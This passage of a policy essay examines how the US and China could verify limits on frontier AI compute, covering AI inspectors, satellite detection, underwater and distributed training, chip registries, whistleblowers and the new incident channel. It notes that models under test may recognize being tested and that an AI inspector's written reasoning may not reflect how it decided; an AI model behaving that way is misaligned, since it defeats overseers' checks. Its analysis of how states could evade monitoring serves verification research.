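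Cankaya suggests keeping the original records so that inspectors can examine them again with newer software. A violator would then have to fool future software too. This works if exposure would still hurt the violator several years later, but not if the violator expects to have superintelligence by then.

Incomplete or misleading evidence may be an even more practical concern. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two AI verifiers 24 files of evidence about computer networks, each with one visible defect, such as outdated information or a summary presented as raw output from a device. Both verifiers accepted all 24. A simple rule-based program, written to catch exactly those defects, rejected them all. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), AI verifiers reversed most of their judgments after receiving information missing from the first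 version of the evidence.

The verifiers in the network study were GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, and stronger models might do better. But both experiments suggest that fixed rules should check where the evidence came from, how old it is and whether any is missing, and that the AI inspector should only interpret evidence that passes these checks. Undeclared uses and hidden sites would still need the separate checks that Baker and colleagues describe.

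A short verdict protects secrets, but it gives human officials nothing to evaluate. They could rerun the inspector to confirm that it produced the verdict, but a reproducible verdict can still be wrong. The encrypted log would help if the inspected state agreed to open it. But the inspector's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and opening many logs would undo the protection that a short verdict provides. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) found that even accurate transcripts can gradually reveal a secret, and suggests restricting access to them and limiting their length. Reviewers could open a few random logs, in addition to those under appeal, to estimate how often the inspector is wrong.

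The hardest objection to answer is that AI inspectors may not be good enough when governments most need them. A laboratory can use its newest model immediately, while the inspector must be a model that both governments have had time to examine. If that takes six months, the inspector will always be at least six months behind. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a recursion that speeds up AI research tenfold. At that pace, six months would equal roughly five years of ordinary progress, and the inspector might no longer be able to assess the work. Cankaya leaves open whether better AI will help inspectors as much as it helps the systems they monitor.

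Governments would therefore be wise to start with checks that need little judgment. Cankaya notes that confirming whether a deployed model is on an approved list is clear-cut, whereas deciding whether to approve a new model is not. Governments could first use the guarded room to check models against the list, then add harder tasks as inspectors improve, because the room can run new software without new hardware. Joint trials with planted instructions and missing files would let both governments measure the inspectors' error rate before relying on any verdict.

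## Hidden data centers and research that needs few chips

Meters, recorders and AI inspectors can only cover sites that a government has declared. The last of Baker and colleagues' four questions concerns hidden sites, which become more attractive to a violator as checks on declared sites improve. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the third task to fail first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks.

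Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs large AI data centers from satellite images and permits, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include the 1.12 million Chinese chips mentioned earlier and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could leave only about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, if one exists.

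Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, or three million chips, although it looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm.

### What satellites can find

Analysts recognize a large AI data center in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. The building may cover only 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or chillers that usually serve much bigger buildings. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

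Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts and that detection gets much harder below that. The figure comes from a single source, Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), which is designed to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

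Four facilities are too few to support a firm limit. A classifier that finds half of small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cutoff could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

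A classifier used to search a whole country also needs a very low false alarm rate. If it scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about searching for unknown sites. It examines two large projects whose locations were public. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch AI's method of counting cooling equipment produced an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

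Satellite images can therefore test a claim about construction and show roughly how large a known site is. But according to the study, they are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones may look like other industrial buildings. The study also describes automated detection as mainly conceptual. Clymer's result gives some reason for optimism, but recognizing data centers in a test sample is easier than finding one that a government has disguised.

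Electricity records could help find hidden data centers if the local power company cooperated. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals can also draw that much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s would need about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a secret site.

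These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range they describe as very uncertain. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### Site size and the threshold

The table compares these detection limits with the compute thresholds in the main proposals. The times use the hardware formula at 40% utilization.

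| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Prospects for detection | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Good, and difficult to defeat | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Good unless the owner hides the site | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very poor | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

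Satellites cannot verify a ban at 10²⁴ operations, because a site with a tenth of the power they can reliably detect could break it in a month. A threshold of 10²⁶ is much easier to verify, because a site at the limit of reliable detection would need most of a year to cross it. That gives other sources of intelligence time to find the site. However, a hidden site with 100,000 chips would need 29 days.

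Verification will get harder even if nobody hides anything. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, a 10,000-chip site could, a year from now, train in 48 days a capability that takes it 290 days today. Computing power per watt is also rising. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one of Google's sites in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At 0.44 kilowatts each, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

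The table also understates the risk of an intelligence recursion. By the earlier estimate, a 1,000-chip site could run 1,000 copies of a 500-billion-parameter model. A government could train the model openly at a declared site and then run the copies at a hidden one, which would never approach a training threshold. An inspecting state that worries mainly about recursion therefore has to find sites of about one megawatt, where satellites are least useful.

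### Underwater data centers

Baker and colleagues warn that searches would struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could operate 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and whether anyone would notice.

Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan with about 400 servers each. But Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any underwater capsule that outsiders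 have verified.

They consider power and cooling manageable. The main obstacle is maintenance, because technicians in a large training cluster constantly replace parts and reconnect cables. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Nobody could repair a sealed capsule without raising it, so the operator would need many spare parts already installed and would still lose a lot of time.

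Once such a site was running, a rival would have trouble finding it:

- **Heat.** In most open coastal water, currents would spread the warmth until the change at the surface was smaller than natural variation.
- **Sound.** Electrical transformers hum at a steady pitch. A listening device might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but it would then usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch.
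- **Sonar.** An underwater vehicle could produce a clear picture of the capsules, but a coastal state could detect the vehicle, so inspectors would need permission to use one.

Construction is much easier to observe. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay power cables. Satellites can track the ships and monitor the shipyards. Watching construction would not reveal a site that a government finished before monitoring began, although repeated maintenance trips might.

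Teague and colleagues conclude that governments are comparatively unlikely to use underwater data centers to break an agreement, because they could hide a data center on land far more easily. They still recommend that intelligence agencies follow the technology. An agreement could also allow listening devices or sonar surveys in suitable waters, and refusing them would be suspicious.

### One model trained across many sites

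Chips at distant sites can train one model together if they share results less often, so comparing each site's size with the threshold can miss training spread across several sites. A violator could use the same approach to weaken limits on links between chips. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) is a family of such methods, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model between merges.

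*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a training method in which the groups of chips don't have to keep pace with one another. A central program merges updates from the groups that are ready, and the others catch up later. The models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google's aim was to make training more reliable when chips fail. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, chips divided into 16 groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method has been used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the US over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with no loss of quality on standard tests.

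Published distributed training runs are much smaller than frontier runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run that used a DiLoCo method. It used 4.8×10²³ operations, which is about half of the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues and about 0.5% of 10²⁶.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what larger runs would require. It assumes every site stays within that treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters, has an ordinary internet connection, and can operate for up to two years. Under those conditions, a violator could reach 10²⁴ operations with two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion.

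Splitting the work also makes the model worse. In the 10²⁶ case, Rahman estimates that the model would only match one that an efficient single-site project could train with about 2×10²⁵ operations. Lower thresholds are easier to evade, since the 10²⁴ case involves almost no such loss.

These figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models up to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values above 10²⁶ very uncertain. Distributed training could make verification harder even if it worked less well than Rahman estimates. A government with ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips each could train models much as one 10,000-chip site would, though less efficiently, without building anything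 that satellites reliably detect.

Monitoring internet traffic would not solve the problem, because nearly all traffic is encrypted and the volumes in Rahman's scenarios are no larger than a household might produce. Rahman rates the effectiveness of traffic monitoring as "very low" against both states and private groups. No measure in the assessment rates higher than "medium" against a state.

### Production records, witnesses and visits

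Since many small buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips. Over 80% of data centers' electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would lead inspectors to many irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks. The chip industry is far more concentrated. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the processors' finest features.

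Production records allow a simple calculation:

**chips that could be hidden = chips produced − chips located − chips confirmed destroyed**

The count would have to be very precise. A 1% error in a total of 20.2 million chips would leave about 200,000 unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in two weeks. To be confident that a rival had hidden no more than 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.95% of the total. Current public data fall far short of that, but governments could require owners to report their chips and examine factories' sales records.

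New chips are easier to track than existing ones. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the number of missing chips would stop growing, and inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories for frontier chips are not feasible today, but their analysis does not cover how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. China would want proof that American companies had reported every purchase, and the US would want the same for chips from Chinese factories. The records would also show each government how fast the other was building.

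Rahman argues that a registry works especially well against distributed training, which needs more chips in total than a single-site run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from an earlier stage of the same research, adds a memory limit to the draft treaty. Owners would have to register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, as well as any with more computing power. Memory matters because it determines how large a model each site can train. MIRI expected the change to nearly double a violator's costs. Rahman's later paper estimates that it would raise costs by about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ operations, and that the violator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

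More sites mean more people who could report the project, and the earlier formula for finding a false record in a sample also applies here. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 39% when 50 people know about the project and 99% when 500 do. Assuming independence is optimistic about detection, since a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. MIRI's confidence that somebody would talk is based on a network of tens of thousands of sites. In Rahman's scenarios, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 34 sites, or a few times that under the memory limit, so a fairly small team might be able to maintain them.

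Rewards and protection could make people more willing to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to violations of chip export rules. Rahman rates whistleblower programs highly against private groups but "low" against states, because a foreign program cannot easily reach or protect someone inside a secret government project.

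A tip or a gap in the records could lead to a challenge inspection. Inspectors need such leads even more for hidden sites than for declared ones, since 50 random visits a year would cover at most 0.5% of the data centers above 0.1 megawatts. Evidence at one site may also reveal the other sites in its network. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites together, since distributed training can continue after losing a few sites.

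A visit can also clear up a false alarm, for example by showing that a building with unusual cooling is a cryptocurrency mine. But visits cannot prove that a government has no hidden sites. The government can only respond to specific suspicions, and a rival that expects a recursion to take just weeks may not wait for every response.

### What inspectors can learn about research

Better algorithms are even harder to detect than small data centers. A new training method may be a short piece of code or an idea that a researcher can remember, and it runs on the same chips as the old one. A RAND report on algorithmic insights counts them among the most strategically valuable assets in AI.

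Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check a ban on such research, but does not decide what the ban should cover. Scher starts from a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in about four days at 40% utilization, and they draw less than a thousandth of the power that satellites can reliably detect. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of this size.

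The other half needed more. Researchers at AI companies report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret project could therefore develop promising methods unnoticed but would have more trouble finding out which ones work well at scale.

Inspectors could review the code for training runs at monitored data centers and ask where any unfamiliar method relevant to frontier AI came from. Scher considers such reviews especially valuable because they would stop a violator from developing a method in secret and then using it on the largest clusters. They would not help if the violator also had a large hidden site.

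Scher lists 28 possible measures in all. The table shows how much some of them could establish.

| Measure | What it could establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of code at declared laboratories | Whether the code contains forbidden methods | Inspectors must confirm that they have all the code and that nobody has fooled the reviewer |
| Resident auditors | Whether a laboratory's daily work matches its plans | They see only declared laboratories and would learn valuable secrets |
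| Registration of research plans | Whether permitted work is drifting toward forbidden work | It is difficult to predict what research will lead to |
| Tests of finished models | Whether capabilities have risen without explanation | Inspectors need access to the models, which may recognize that they are being tested |
| Interviews and search warrants | Whether particular people are hiding a project | Inspectors must already know whom to suspect |

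Resident auditors have a precedent in the US, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors can compare a plant's operation with detailed technical rules, but an auditor at an AI laboratory would have to decide whether a project to make chatbots cheaper was also a step toward superintelligence. The same method could easily do both, so honest laboratories would face many doubtful accusations.

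Testing finished models is the only measure in the table that examines the results of research. If a country's models improved while its declared computing power and methods stayed the same, hidden work would be a likely explanation. But researchers cannot yet accurately predict how a given amount of computation and data will affect a model's abilities, so Scher treats a surprising result as a reason to investigate rather than proof of hidden work.

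A ban that inspectors can only partly check might still slow research considerably. Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most companies, investors and scientists obey the law. If the exponential rate of progress fell in the same proportion, then with 10% of the effort, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to about 1.2-fold, and a tenfold gain would take almost 13 years. Both the guess and the assumption that progress slows in proportion to effort are speculative, and neither applies well to a government that runs a secret project and exempts it from the law.

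At present, inspectors can also watch researchers. Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could notice if a group of them stopped publishing or moved to an unexplained employer. Like whistleblowing, this evidence will weaken as AI systems take over the work. Governments may find it easier to justify monitoring AI systems closely than monitoring people closely, but AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research with little human help.

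## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

The US and China have so far agreed to much less than inspections or power meters. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and says the next exchange is due by November. The terms Stan quotes set no threshold and give neither government a right to receive declarations from the other or inspect its facilities.

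The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, which the two leaders agreed to adopt, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary commercial model. Stan notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is also unclear what notifications each side would give the other.

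Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the leaders' May summit, but Washington did not immediately issue a parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said in September that the first dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade talks.

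This arrangement puts economic officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the AI dialogue, but they probably would not decide whether to sabotage a data center. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They might need to use those communications instead to handle a false alarm about a secret military project.

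### The Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the November talks had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

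When Trump and Xi met on November 19, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue in November.

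Neither outcome gives a rival anything to measure. The second concerns how armed forces use AI, not how developers build it, and an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer considered a model's recommendation or simply approved it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but the report deserves caution because it comes from a minor financial news site. "Minimum guardrails" could serve as a threshold only if the governments specified what the guardrails forbid.

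Trump's public position leaves little room for anything more ambitious. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's version of the Straits Times report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

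Kratsios's opposition to global rules does not necessarily rule out a bilateral arrangement. Visits by each country's own officials might be compatible with it, but the jointly governed secretariat in Daley's proposal would be much harder to defend in Washington. Xi's position sounds more favorable to verification, but it commits China to very little, since a government can support human control of AI without admitting inspectors. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries also remain divided over AI chips and export controls.

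### What the channel could do about a false alarm

Suppose American analysts see power use jump at a Chinese data center and suspect an intelligence recursion. An incident channel would let the US government ask Beijing about it and perhaps get an answer the same day, giving it an option other than attacking. Without the channel, it would have to wait for better intelligence while pressure to act builds.

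The channel may not work this way, however. Bessent has described a system in which each side promptly warns the other about serious incidents involving its own models. To clear up a false alarm, the worried government would need to ask about the other side's models, and someone would have to be obliged to reply.

A reply is convincing only if a government with something to hide would be unlikely to give it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

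**odds of a violation after the reply = odds before × (chance that a violator would give this reply ÷ chance that an innocent government would)**

If Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that the site has crossed the threshold, and Beijing replies that the site runs a cloud service, the chance remains 10%, because a violator would say the same. If Beijing also sends records that an innocent government could always produce but a violator could fake only a quarter of the time, the chance falls to about 3%. The channel delivers the records quickly, but they lower the chance because they are hard to fake.

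Some messages are easier to believe than others:

| Message | Reason to lie | What the recipient could check |
|---|---|---|
| One of our models is out of control and may attack your networks | Weak, because the warning is embarrassing | Its own network records |
| We will start a large training run next month | Moderate, since the sender may understate the size | Satellite images and any power readings |
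| The site you asked about runs a cloud service | Strong, if it does not | Little without records or a visit |
| We have stopped the project you complained about | Strong | Whether the site has gone quiet, but not whether the work has moved |

The channel is therefore best suited to accidents, where both governments want the recipient to believe the message. The original American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Deterrence thresholds are harder to handle because a government that knows whether it has crossed one may benefit from hiding that information.

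Asking about a particular building also carries risks. Its owner learns that a rival has noticed it, and perhaps how. A violator could also use the exchange to buy time. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a week of vague replies would cover about a quarter of the run. The governments could limit such delays by agreeing on a deadline for answers and on the evidence that should accompany them. Neither step needs new technology. They could discuss both at the leaders' next meeting, which Bessent has said will be in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

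Even an honest reply can be wrong, because private companies run most American AI data centers and an official in Washington may not know what those companies are doing. A government can answer reliably only if it has good information about the laboratories in its country.

### Domestic auditors and a foreign audience

Audits could provide some of that information. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the EU, US and China have adopted laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit compliance with AI safety standards. Developers must also report what their systems can do.

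If American auditors examined how companies used their chips and shared their findings with the government, Washington could answer China's questions more accurately. Beijing would still have little reason to accept the answers, because the auditors work under a government that wants to protect its AI projects from sabotage. Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese audit of DeepSeek on the same terms. The United Nations paper states more generally that developers' own reports do not replace external oversight and verification.

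Coverage is another problem, because audits of private companies might not extend to a secret government project.

Domestic records would be more useful to a rival if the rival held some evidence of them in advance. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Beijing's Tsinghua University, argues that systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that these need not stay with the developer alone. The two governments could combine such records with the incident channel:

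1. Each week, auditors record how every declared site used its chips.
2. They send the rival government a hash of the record, which does not reveal the contents.
3. If the rival later raises an alarm about a site, the inspected state supplies the records for the relevant weeks.
4. The rival checks that they match the hashes it already holds.

This would prove that nobody had written the records in response to the question. To conceal a 90-day training run, a violator would have to prepare about 13 false weekly records before knowing which weeks the rival would ask about. The false records would also have to match any chip counts and power readings from the site.

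The inspected state might not want to hand over full records. An essay in Lawfare suggests the two countries could check compliance with an AI treaty using privacy-preserving computation. An agreed program could report, without revealing the records, whether any job at the site had exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

A record that was false from the start would pass both tests, and neither would reveal a hidden site. Domestic audits could therefore satisfy a rival only if the rival could check some entries itself, by choosing sites to visit or samples to re-run. On their own, audits would mainly prevent a well-meaning government from giving a false answer by mistake.

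### Joint research on verification

On November 24, 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, 12 researchers from China, the US and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the US and China could check each other's AI commitments. It draws lessons from past cooperation and then examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. Inspectors could test a claim such as "no cluster at these ten sites trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations this year", but not a goal such as "humans will keep control of AI". The governments' statements contain no testable claims of this kind.

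Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Most of the measures proposed elsewhere fit one of these. Audits, interviews and visits are oversight-based, zero-knowledge proofs are proof-based, and meters, network recorders and reporting by chips are infrastructure-based. In the weekly-record scheme, auditors would provide oversight, hashes would prove that nobody had rewritten the records, and power meters could help show whether the entries were true.

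Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. They present verification as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may require more ambitious measures. Their caution about what governments could use now fits the evidence on individual methods, since chip counts could begin soon but several instruments exist only as prototypes or simulations.

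The United States and China could develop verification methods through joint research that both trust. Working together would ease each side's fear that the other's instruments are spying devices. Researchers can begin before their governments agree on a threshold, since a reliable power meter would be useful whether the threshold is 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that verification is relatively well suited to cooperation between rivals. It compared research areas by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. The two papers are not fully independent, because Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann contributed to both. Verification research also has security risks, since a team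 that looks for ways to cheat an instrument may find one and keep it secret.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The letter addresses the concerns behind deterrence more directly than the incident channel does, because automated AI research could become an intelligence recursion. A government could support the ability to slow down, as the letter requests, without first deciding when a slowdown would be justified.

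IFP recommends that the two governments use the US–China dialogue to jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, while countries with national AI institutes build up the necessary technical skills. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in the Substack newsletter amodo, argues that verification technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. It proposes combining the technology with intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and audits.

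The dialogue's planned exchange of testing methods would be a natural place to start. Engineers could add a joint trial of a power meter on a single server without either government having to open a working data center. Extending the trial to real sites would be much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit verification before the technology does. For example, an American company might refuse to release its records to a Chinese official even if the equipment protecting them worked perfectly.

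## Whether shared observation reduces false alarms

No single measure covers everything a government wants to know about its rival. The table shows which of Baker and colleagues' four questions each of the main measures helps to answer: (1) whether declared uses are reported accurately, (2) whether those uses have the required properties, (3) whether there is undeclared work at declared sites, and (4) whether there is undeclared work at hidden sites.

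| Measure | Questions | How soon | What a rival learns | Where activity could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | None alone; they supply claims to check | Once governments agree | Dates and sizes of runs | Smaller runs, or longer use of existing models |
| Visits and chip counts | Parts of 3 and 4 | Almost immediately; secure chip identities in one to three years | Layout and computing capacity of sites | Small or hidden sites |
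| Power meters | 3 | Several months for simple designs | Rhythm of the work, and more at faster reading rates | Work within the margin of error |
| Network recordings and re-runs | 1 and 3, with evidence for 2 | One to three years | Results of checks, unless spies reach the archive | Work whose results stay inside the cluster |
| Reporting by chips | 1 and 3 | Location now; secure usage reports in the 2030s | Approximate locations and amounts of computing | Older chips, and chips made without reporting |
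| AI inspectors | 2 | Prototypes only | Verdicts, plus any leaks | Projects left off the list of files |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All four, in principle | Soon | Whatever the witness knows | Small, loyal teams and automated research |
| Satellites and production records | 4 | Satellites now, for sites above about 10 megawatts | Site locations and the pace of chip production | Small, scattered sites |
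| Incident channel | None alone; it carries answers | Agreed in September 2026, with unclear procedures | Which sites worry the other side | Any project whose owner can stall |

Inspectors need fewer answers to verify some rules than others. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the total computing power a country may own requires only the fourth answer, because it does not matter how the owner uses the chips. A rule that a company must run the model it advertises, and not a cheaper one, requires only the first. A ban on intelligence recursion is much harder to verify because it forbids a use of chips that could take place anywhere, so inspectors need all four answers.

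Governments can also pay for faster detection. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations ten times as often would detect violations about ten times as fast, at roughly ten times the cost. But saving a few hours is worth little if officials then spend days asking for clarification and deciding what to do.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, but they show how inspections and hidden sites interact. Suppose that 2% of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous, meaning that they have crossed the threshold. Out of 1,000 projects, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. Intelligence agencies flag 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones, or 18 and 98. The chance that a flagged project is dangerous is therefore:

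**18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 15.5%**

Inspectors then visit every flagged project. They wrongly clear 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly accuse 5% of the harmless ones. In the last row of the table, half of the dangerous projects are at hidden sites, and inspectors who visit the declared site clear those projects 95% of the time.

| Result | Dangerous projects | Harmless projects | Chance that a project is dangerous |
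|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, before inspection | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Adverse inspection | 16.2 | 4.9 | 77% |
| Clean inspection | 1.8 | 93.1 | 1.9% |
| Clean inspection, with half of dangerous projects hidden | 9.45 | 93.1 | 9.2% |

Inspections greatly reduce false alarms in this example. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would attack 98 harmless ones. If it attacked only after an adverse inspection, it would attack about five harmless ones, whether or not there were hidden sites.

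A government that relies on intelligence alone misses two of the 20 dangerous projects. If it also relies on inspections, it misses about four when all projects are at declared sites, and about 11 when half of the dangerous ones have moved to hidden sites that inspectors cannot enter.

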